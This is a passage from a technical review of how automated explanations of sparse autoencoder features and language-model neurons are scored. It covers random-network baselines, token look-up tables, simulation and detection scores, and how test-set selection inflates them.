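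Entropy is evidence of abstractness only in combination with the score, since the control also has high entropy but no meaningful features. Among the ten random-network features in the table, the four with entropy below 0.1 scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the two above 0.3 scored 0.62 and 0.66. In the full sample, too, random networks' explanations get worse as activation spreads over more tokens, but the trained network has some features with both high entropy and a high score. One in layer 20 responds to parts of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90.

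Low entropy can also occur because one token is far more common than another, as with "the" and "isthmus". The comparison between networks is safer because the text and its token frequencies are the same for all of them.

### Similar averages, different features

The main reply to Heap and colleagues is that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest kind to explain. A random network has many of them, so it can match the average score of a trained network whose features are harder to describe. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They recommend random baselines and direct measures of abstractness, and they don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

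One example in the appendix is a feature in layer 12 of the random network. Its explanation is about body parts and objects held in the hand, "often implying direct human action or involvement". Three of the feature's five text samples contain the phrase "On the other hand". The feature seems to respond to the token "hand" in any sense, and the explainer added a specific meaning. The explanation still scored 0.92, since it leads a scorer to the right token.

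In layer 28 of the trained network, all five examples for another feature are about the company Procter & Gamble. The explainer described short fragments of words, and this explanation scored 0.71. It missed the more specific explanation, perhaps because the active tokens were pieces of the company's name. Ranking the two features by score would make the one from the random network look better understood.

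Bricken and colleagues had already compared trained and random networks in 2023 and found a clearer difference. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the distribution of the weights but not their arrangement. The SAE trained on the shuffled model had many single-token features, for words such as "span", "file" and "nature". Its other features were active on arbitrary-looking parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, automated scores separated the trained and random networks well in that study.

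Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for small random networks. The placement of the SAEs may also contribute. Bricken and colleagues used activations from inside the model's feed-forward layer, whereas the residual stream is a sum that includes the token's embedding. Token identity should be easier to recover from the residual stream, even when the other terms in the sum are random.

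The type of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite research on models of board games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely in text, so the data already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare, and it depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network can't detect it from the identity of one token.

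Researchers can also look at how a feature affects the model's output. An SAE is trained only on activations at its own layer, not on how later layers use them, so a match between the tokens a feature promotes and the text that activates it is evidence about the network. One feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small is active on girls' names, and strongly on "ole" when it completes "Carole", but not on "ole" alone. Its direct effect is to make girls' names more likely as the next token. Neither part of this description involves token frequency. Deleting a feature and measuring the change in the model's predictions is a stronger test of whether the model uses it.

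### Where the random networks' structure could come from

Heap and colleagues propose two causes, both based on superposition. This is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by keeping only a few active at a time. Text may already have this structure, which random weights would then preserve. Random networks may also strengthen it, or create it from inputs that lack it.

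Their argument for preservation uses a simple model. Suppose a long, sparse list of features $z$ produces a shorter activation vector $x$ through a matrix $D$, with a little noise $\epsilon$ added. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$x=Dz+\epsilon,\qquad Wx=(WD)z+W\epsilon$$

The same sparse list $z$ still generates the output. Only the directions and the noise have changed, so an SAE could in principle recover the features as before. If $z$ encodes which token is present, this explains how "tasks" could keep its own feature after passing through random layers.

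Real networks also apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU, so the team tested a small random network with two layers. In one illustration, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions. When plotted, both the inputs and the outputs lie along several arms. The space between the arms is emptier in the outputs, which suggests that the random network strengthened the structure.

A larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active per sample. The comparison data were Gaussian vectors with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. The team measured superposition indirectly, by counting the active SAE features needed for a given reconstruction quality. The sparse inputs needed far fewer than the Gaussian ones. Most of that difference disappeared after both passed through the random network, because the Gaussian data became much easier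 to represent sparsely. Random networks therefore seem able to create some of the structure that SAEs are designed to detect.

The result was less clear for pre-trained GloVe vectors, a standard set of word representations. They were closer to their Gaussian comparison than the artificial data had been, but passing the GloVe vectors or the Gaussian data through a random network again made them easier to represent. The paper does not settle which cause matters more in Pythia. The small network also has no attention and no residual stream, which would give token identity a direct route to every later layer.

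### Random dictionaries for a trained network

A dictionary can also be random while the language model is not. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept Gemma 2 2B as it was and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
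- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random values, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE, using up to 15 top-activating passages per feature. It then tried to distinguish 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. The abstract reports an accuracy of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The figure closest to 0.87 in the detailed results is 0.88, for the Soft-Frozen version of one SAE type.

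That baseline is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each decoder vector turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, so its learned part can be three-quarters as long as its random part. More importantly, explanations describe when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Training the encoder can therefore improve a feature's activations even if the decoder vectors never move.

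The Frozen Encoder is therefore the more relevant test for explanations, and its results are much weaker, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for features whose activation patterns are random projections with a learned threshold. Random directions in BERT also looked meaningful. In both cases the network was trained, so a random direction could pick up structure that the network had learned. These results are a reason to doubt how much SAE training contributes, but they don't show that the underlying model learned nothing.

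### Frequency and what a dictionary learns

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover features that are known in advance. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 invented features, about 20 of which were active in each sample. In one version, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, to imitate the uneven activation rates of real features. Each SAE had 3,200 features, one for each invented feature.

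With uneven frequencies, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance in the data. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The training objective gives a reason. If an SAE leaves out feature $i$, with frequency $p_i$ and strength $c_i$ when active, the average squared error rises by roughly

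$$p_i\,E[c_i^2]$$

The strengths follow the same distribution for every feature, so the most common feature matters about 20,000 times as much as the rarest. Under the paper's frequency distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well without most of the rare features.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so its drop to 43% with uneven frequencies is good evidence of a frequency effect. The other three types of SAE recovered almost nothing even when all features were equally common. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. Uneven frequencies determined which features those SAEs found, but something else prevented them from finding more.

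This bias occurs before anyone writes an explanation. The earlier formulas used $r_t$, the probability that a feature is active on token $t$, to represent the feature's own behaviour. But that behaviour results from training, so it depends on what was common in the SAE's training text. This effect is separate from that of $p_t$ in the probing corpus.

The two biases need different remedies. If the dictionary has a feature for rare geographical terms but the explainer is given mostly examples of "the", reweighting the examples may correct the explanation. If those terms were so rare that the SAE never learned a feature for them, no choice of examples will help. A researcher could separate the effects by retraining the SAE on reweighted text while keeping the probing corpus fixed, and then reweighting the probing corpus while keeping the SAE fixed. The synthetic experiment has no tokens and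 no explainer, so it is evidence only about what dictionaries learn.

### Features that don't come back

When researchers can't know the true features, they can still check whether an SAE finds the same ones when it is retrained. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this with 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data but different random starting values. A feature counts as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder vector. About 10% of features were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95%.

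Their explanations used different vocabulary. For explanations with a detection score above 0.7, the table shows the share containing each word.

| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The explanation of a typical unstable feature was about words starting with "Tro", while that of a typical stable feature was about the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from its explanation alone.

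Token frequency may contribute to this difference. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and byte-pair encoding tends to split rare words into fragments. A feature for a few rare words would therefore often be active on fragments, and "substring" would be a fair description of the tokens shown to the explainer. The vocabulary comparison doesn't match the two groups by activation rate, so it can't separate the effect of instability from that of rarity.

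The study also measured token entropy, but it counted the positions where a feature was active in a large held-out text, whereas Heap and colleagues weighted tokens by activation strength. The two papers' entropies are therefore not comparable. For example, if a feature is active ten times on "record" with strength 9 and ten times on "records" with strength 1, its entropy is 0.69 by counts but 0.33 by activation. By counts, unstable features tended to be active on a narrower range of tokens, although both stable and unstable features included some with low entropy and some with high entropy.

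When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The explanation scores did not reveal this, as detection scores could still be high. The drop is somewhat surprising if random networks mostly yield single-token features, because each token keeps its own vector and every run could find it. One possible reason is that these dictionaries had 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run may have covered different tokens or combined them differently.

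Stability isn't a direct measure of learning either. Unstable features from different runs occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space, so the SAEs may have been dividing up the same real structure in different ways. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. For the same trained GPT-2, at most 0.6% of features were unstable in ordinary ReLU SAEs, compared with 5–12% in TopK SAEs.

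## Simulation scores and the token look-up table

Explanations of random networks scored well largely because naming the right token is often enough to predict where a unit is active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had checked for this in the first study of simulation scoring, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by comparing GPT-4's explanations with a table that lists each token's average activation and ignores context.

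### The neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method of explaining a unit with one language model and simulating it with another. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of 48 layers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran the model on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data, about 3.8 million tokens. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a long list, with one token and its activation on each line, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation.

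The activations in the list were whole numbers from 0 to 10. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the team set negative values to zero, scaled the rest and rounded them. GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted a number on the same scale for every token in new excerpts.

Keeping five excerpts out of 60,000 is very selective highest-value sampling, so common tokens have the same advantage here that "the" had over "isthmus".

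OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI considered most of these neurons not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were lower in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Single-token features are also most common in early layers.

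### Random and selected passages

Bills and colleagues reported two versions of the score. Random-only scoring uses passages drawn at random from the corpus, so it measures how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activations on ordinary text. Top-and-random scoring mixes random passages with passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and the published scores used five of each.

One reason for adding top passages is that many units are rarely active. The hypothetical geography feature is active at 0.34% of positions, so five random 64-token passages would contain about one active position and have a one in three chance of containing none, which would leave the correlation undefined. The other reason is that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A short explanation can't cover them all, but it may still describe the neuron's strongest activations.

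Bai and Ma (2024) explain in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* that top-and-random scores are higher when a neuron is consistently active on the tokens its explanation describes, while random-only scores are higher when it stays inactive on irrelevant ones. They trained small models with GPT-2's design and scored their neurons both ways. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, neurons in the 12-layer model averaged 6.3 on top-and-random and 2.7 on random-only. In the one-layer model, the averages were 8.8 and 8.9.

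The choice of passages can reverse a conclusion. Bai and Ma also built CRATE, a language model designed to have sparse activations. Training an SAE on CRATE lowered its top-and-random score by 10.2 points but raised its score by 34.8 points on Anthropic's version of simulation, which uses much shorter passages. They attribute poor SAE scores on long passages to the features being inactive at nearly 99% of positions.

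### The same explanation at 0.44 and 0.90

A small example shows how much selection can change a score. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on only at some occurrences of "the". In 1,000 random tokens, "the" occurs 50 times, and the feature is on at 10 of them. The explanation is "the word 'the'", so the simulator predicts that the feature is on at all 50.

If there are $N$ tokens, $W$ occurrences of the word and $F$ activations, all on that word, then the correlation is

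$$r=\sqrt{\frac{F\,(N-W)}{W\,(N-F)}} $$

For the random text, $r$ is 0.44. If the scorer instead uses 100 selected tokens, in which the feature is again active 10 times but "the" occurs only 12 times, the same explanation scores 0.90. The score is higher because the selection has removed most of the cases in which the explanation is wrong.

An explanation that also described the right context would score 1 on both sets. Selection therefore reduces the gain in score from describing the context from 0.56 to 0.10.

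The effect is this strong only when the passages are short and cut closely around the activations. In ten passages of 64 tokens, "the" would occur about 32 times. If the feature were active on two of those occurrences in each of the five top passages, the explanation would score 0.55, not much above its score on random text. Long passages contain enough uses of a very common word on which the feature is inactive to lower the score of a wrong explanation.

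For rarer words, such as "stop" in the earlier example, even long passages seldom contain the ordinary uses that would expose the error.

### What the table predicts

For each token $w$, the look-up table stores $\mu_w$, the neuron's average activation over all occurrences of $w$. It predicts $\mu_w$ whenever the current token is $w$, regardless of the surrounding text. In the example, the table holds 0.2 for "the" and 0 for everything else. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the table scores 0.44 on the random text, the same as the explanation "the word 'the'".

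Token frequency doesn't affect the individual entries, apart from making those for rare tokens noisier, but it does affect the score. Write $p_w$ for the token's frequency and $\mu$ for the neuron's overall average. If the averages are exact, the table's correlation on random text is

$$r_{\text{table}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_w p_w\,(\mu_w-\mu)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}$$

The look-up table's correlation with the feature's activations is the square root of the share of activation variance that comes from differences between tokens. No prediction based on the current token alone can have a higher correlation, so the table's score is an upper limit for every explanation that ignores context.

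For the geography feature, treated as on or off, the look-up table scores 0.52. An explanation that names only the thousand rare geographical terms scores 0.49. One that names only "the" scores 0.18, even though "the" accounts for 74% of the active positions. With enough text, random-only scoring would therefore reject the "the" explanation, which an explainer is likely to write from randomly chosen activating examples. Five random passages are far too little text, because they have a 73% chance of containing none of the rare terms.

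#### When the table does as well as a sentence

Unless the difference is due to sampling error, an explanation that scores higher than the table must have captured something about context. The OpenAI team used this comparison to look for interesting neurons. According to their contributions statement, it led to many non-trivial ones, including neurons for similes.

A token look-up table can match or beat an explanation for at least two reasons. The neuron may respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and the explanation may describe those tokens incompletely. Or the neuron may depend on context that the explainer missed. The table's score helps distinguish these cases. A score near 1 means that context matters little, while a low score means that most of the variation depends on context.

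The comparison also somewhat favors the table over the sentence, because the table can have an entry for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and so can hold thousands of times as much information as a short phrase. Bills and colleagues therefore added a third method, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the tokens with the highest averages in the table. If that explanation predicts as well as one written from full passages, the passages' context added nothing useful to the explanation.

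Atkinson and Feucht reproduce the plot of all three methods by layer, in which GPT-4's passage-based explanations worked less well in deeper layers. This decline doesn't by itself show that later neurons depend more on context, because those neurons may just be harder to put into words.

#### A table for each layer of another model

A related experiment gives more detail about what a table misses. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a six-layer model whose activation function encourages each neuron to respond to one thing. For each neuron, they took 20 top-activating passages, built a table from half and tested it on the rest. They also built a graph that records which earlier tokens must be present for the neuron to activate.

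Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the method predicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Layer | Table precision | Table recall | Table F1 | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
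| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The table's recall falls only slightly with depth, so most activations still occur on tokens that activated the neuron before. Its precision falls by more than half, because those tokens increasingly appear without activating the neuron. An explanation that names only the tokens would have the same problem. The graph does better in every layer, which shows that the context contains usable information.

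These figures can't replace OpenAI's. Foote and colleagues stored each token's highest activation rather than its average, so one strong activation on "the" would make the table predict activation at every "the". The average would have been much lower. The test passages were also all top-activating.

EleutherAI tested more directly whether GPT-2 SAE features depend on context. It selected features with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature was still active. A substantial share of features in early layers passed this test, so a list of tokens is close to a complete explanation of them.

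*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) builds a look-up table into the SAE itself. It adds a stored vector for the current token to the SAE's reconstruction, so the dictionary no longer has to reconstruct what the token alone predicts. This should leave more of the dictionary for representing context, though it doesn't prevent a feature from responding to a single token.

### Testing the most confident explanations

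An explanation can score high and still be wrong about words that rarely occur in the test passages. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". A top-and-random test can expose this error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

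To find such errors, they chose 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. In what they call the observational mode, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

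The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. So, on average, a neuron was inactive on 36% of the words its explanation covered, and the explanation missed half of the text that activated the neuron. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real explanations did contain information.

One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for colours, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". GPT-2 splits "magenta" into two fragments, as it often does with rarer words. This may be why the neuron was not active on it, although the test would have counted activation on either fragment.

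Part of the gap between these results and the original scores comes from weighting. Huang and colleagues count every listed word equally, whereas a simulation score counts words as often as they occur in the test passages. A neuron that responds to common colour words but not rare ones can therefore score well on simulation and badly under equal weighting. Equal weighting is appropriate for testing whether the neuron represents colour.

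The recall figure calls for more caution than the precision figure. The test counted any activation above zero, but GPT-4 had seen only each neuron's strongest excerpts, so some of the missed text may have activated the neuron only weakly. A low threshold makes high precision easier to achieve, so the 36% error rate on covered words is stronger evidence against the explanations.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score across 300 neurons, all of which scored between 0.8 and 1. This suggests that, above 0.8, a higher score is no reason for extra confidence in an explanation. It doesn't show that simulation scores are useless in general, because a narrow range weakens any correlation.

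#### Changing the neurons' values

Huang and colleagues also used an intervention mode to test whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their explanations suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is". The researchers would run it on that prompt but replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001.

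They grouped explanations about numbers, verbs, times and locations, and designed two tasks for each concept. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations scored for the concept, replaced the activations of the top 1% to 100%, and measured how often the output changed as expected. They compared this with selecting neurons at random and with selecting neurons that had high activations on the relevant tokens and low activations on other tokens in the test prompts.

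On most tasks, the neurons chosen through GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as random ones. Those chosen for numbers had a larger effect than random neurons, but a far smaller one than neurons chosen by their token activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by token activation accounted for 80% of the total effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour.

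Selecting neurons by token activation had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4's explanations were based on other text and had to generalize to those prompts. Even so, anyone using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would have done little better than by choosing at random.

### OpenAI's defence and the ablation score

OpenAI warned that the correlations its explanations describe may not hold on unfamiliar text, and that the explanations leave out a neuron's effects on later parts of the network. It didn't present them as accounts of how the neurons work. Sentences written by GPT-3.5 differ from GPT-2's training data, so some failures in the observational mode are the kind OpenAI warned about. But if an explanation says a neuron responds to days of the week, and the neuron doesn't activate on "Thursday" in an ordinary sentence,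 the explanation is a poor fit under any reasonable reading.

Bills and colleagues also had evidence that their scores were related to the model's output. In ablation scoring, they replaced a neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1-\frac{E_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{E_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

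Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, and AvgJSD is its average over token positions. A score of 1 means the simulated activations preserve the output perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. The team found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this measure, which takes more compute. Human judges also tended to prefer higher-scoring explanations.

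Some agreement between the two scores follows from the arithmetic. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. If the output is about equally sensitive at every position, then

$$\text{ablation score}\approx 1-\frac{\sum(a-s)^2}{\sum(a-\mu)^2}$$

When the simulated activations are scaled for the best fit, the right-hand side equals $r^2$. The explanation "the word 'the'" would have an ablation score of about 0.19 on the random text and 0.81 on the selected text. Ablation scoring therefore doesn't remove the effect of selecting passages.

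It also doesn't conflict with the intervention results. The formula divides by the effect of replacing the neuron's activations with their average, so a neuron with almost no influence on the output can still have a perfect ablation score. Huang and colleagues asked a separate question: whether a neuron has enough influence to change an answer about a concept.

### Later explainers and simulators

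The performance results from both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern an old model's neurons and explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. Paulo and colleagues have since found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons at each position.

Bills and colleagues had already tried explaining directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. They wrote an explanation for a random direction, adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random scoring, compared with 0.147 for neurons, so some directions are much easier to describe than neurons. But searching for predictable directions may favour simple token patterns, so comparing these directions with a look-up table would be especially useful.

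Changes to the prompt mattered mainly for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of activations with the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it went from 0.121 to 0.124, a difference within sampling error. GPT-4 apparently gained little from seeing every token's exact activation.

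Other methods revise the explanation after testing it. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and then rewrite the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's explanation into separate meanings and refines each one using activation feedback. This could keep the explanation from leaving out a less common meaning, provided the original examples include both meanings.

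Better simulators have made less difference to OpenAI's original data. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen got an average score of 0.197 with a newer simulator and 0.160 with GPT-4, using the same explanations and passages. A better simulator also can't supply missing counterexamples. Van der Ben and colleagues, who used Gemini Flash as the simulator, found that choices in the pipeline affected scores more than the kind of SAE did.

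Cost has limited the use of larger samples. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that simulating a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $96,000, compared with $2,540 for detection or fuzzing. Detection and fuzzing can therefore cover far more ordinary text in which a common word occurs without activating the feature, for the same budget.

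## Detection and fuzzing scores, and rules that ignore the explanation

Detection and fuzzing take little enough compute to run on a lot of ordinary text, but researchers usually run them on small test sets with about as many activating passages as inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 of each and takes its activating passages from the upper half of the activation range. In ordinary text, most features are inactive in nearly every passage, so a small error rate on inactive passages can produce far more false matches than true ones.

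### What a balanced test set hides

Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages. A scorer using the explanation accepts 90% of those passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 95%, or 0.925, well above the median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for detection.

Precision, the share of accepted passages that really activate the feature, is much lower on ordinary text. If a share $p$ of all passages activate it, *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the precision as

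$$\frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.018$$

Here TPR is the recall, and FPR is the share of inactive passages that the scorer accepts. Out of a million passages, the scorer would accept 900 correctly and 49,950 wrongly. On a balanced test set, the same scorer would have a precision of 95%.

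Balanced accuracy barely rises when precision improves for a feature this rare. Cutting the scorer's false acceptances from 5% of inactive passages to 0.09% would raise its precision from 1.8% to 50%, but its balanced accuracy only from 0.925 to 0.950. A test with 100 random inactive passages is also too small to confirm the improvement. Even if the scorer accepted none of them, its actual false acceptance rate could be as high as 3%, which would leave precision at about 3%.

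This problem is smaller for features that are active more often. The geography feature is active at 0.34% of positions, so it would be active in about 10% of 32-token passages if its activations were independent. With the same two error rates, its precision would be 67%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for evaluating language models used as judges because it doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are. This makes it useful for comparing features with different activation rates. But estimating how well an explanation would do on ordinary text requires the two error rates separately, along with the feature's activation rate.

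Published precision figures also depend on the test set. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64. If its test sets were balanced, these figures imply that the scorer accepted roughly 11% of inactive passages. For a feature active in 1% of ordinary passages, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.05. The paper attributes the low recall to testing explanations of the top examples on weaker activations too.

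The test set could explain much of the apparent conflict with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which warns that explanations tend to be too broad, with good recall and poor precision. An explanation can have high precision on balanced passages and low precision on ordinary text. The 2024 paper adds that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become sparser, and the formula also gives lower precision as $p$ falls.

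### Random and harder negatives

Random negatives rarely include a word in the wrong context unless the word is very common. This is why the explanation "the word 'stop'" scored above 0.99 on detection in the invented corpus, although half of the word's occurrences don't activate the feature.

Suppose a researcher instead chooses the inactive passages so that a share $h$ of them contain "stop". The broad explanation's balanced accuracy becomes about $1 - h/2$, while the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" stays at 0.85. The narrow explanation scores higher once $h$ exceeds 30%, so the ranking depends on the researcher's choice of $h$. If every inactive passage contains "stop", the broad explanation drops to 0.5, no better than guessing. The researcher also can't convert a score from these hard negatives into precision on ordinary text without knowing how common such passages are.

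One solution is to report both kinds of score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation against up to 50 random passages where the target feature is inactive and, separately, against up to 50 where it is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder vector is active. EleutherAI had earlier tried similar near misses. The 2026 paper also has two language models score each other's explanations.

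*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* chooses similar features by the overlap in their activations instead of their decoder vectors. A judge then compares how well the explanation fits a passage for the target feature with how well it fits a passage for a similar one. The paper also proposes a correction that needs less computation, which divides the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. One label in its data, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features, so a detection score of 0.9 would become 0.009. The score would drop this much even if the label were accurate for all 101 features, so the corrected score mostly measures how distinctive a label is.

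Harder negatives can't help when the corpus contains none. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the corpus without "Hello" before it, the explanation is likely to omit "Hello" and still get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of their explanations into text-matching patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. The match was almost perfect for about half of the features (F1 of at least 0.995), and the explanations of the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

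An explanation can also be vague and still help the scorer. In the paper on Kronecker factorization, one feature is active on phrases such as "said in a statement". Its explanation mentions speech attribution, but also prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers". Nearly every English passage contains a prepositional phrase, so a scorer that applied the explanation literally would have accepted almost every passage. The explanation still scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, probably because the scorer relied on the part about speech.

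*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* replaces the yes-or-no question with a ranking. The scorer reads three passages with high, medium and low activation and tries to put them in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. In a test with 80 artificial features, each wrong explanation swapped the high and medium activations. Ranking scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. This test strongly favours ranking, because the swap doesn't change which passages activate the feature and so leaves no difference for yes-or-no scoring to detect. Ranking would be a poor test of the "stop" explanation, because the passages it ranks come mostly from text in which the feature is active.

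### The missing-label and extra-label tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether common measures penalize explanations for being too broad or too narrow. Their example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. The correct explanation is "pet", but "animal" also has perfect recall because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" also has perfect precision because both dogs activate it. Neither measure alone can therefore show that "pet" is the best explanation.

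The team's tests represent an explanation as a list of labels that record which inputs contain the concept. The missing-label test removes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-label test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. To pass, a measure's score must drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, on real image and language models as well as on idealised units that match their concepts perfectly.

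The table shows the share of real units for which the score dropped.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | No |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |

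Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, often does not reveal that an explanation is too broad. The area under the ROC curve, which Heap and colleagues used to compare trained and random networks, often has the same problem.

These failures depend on how rare the concept is. Take an idealised unit that is active on a share $p$ of inputs. Doubling its labels makes the explanation wrong on a share $p/(1-p)$ of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy drops by

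$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

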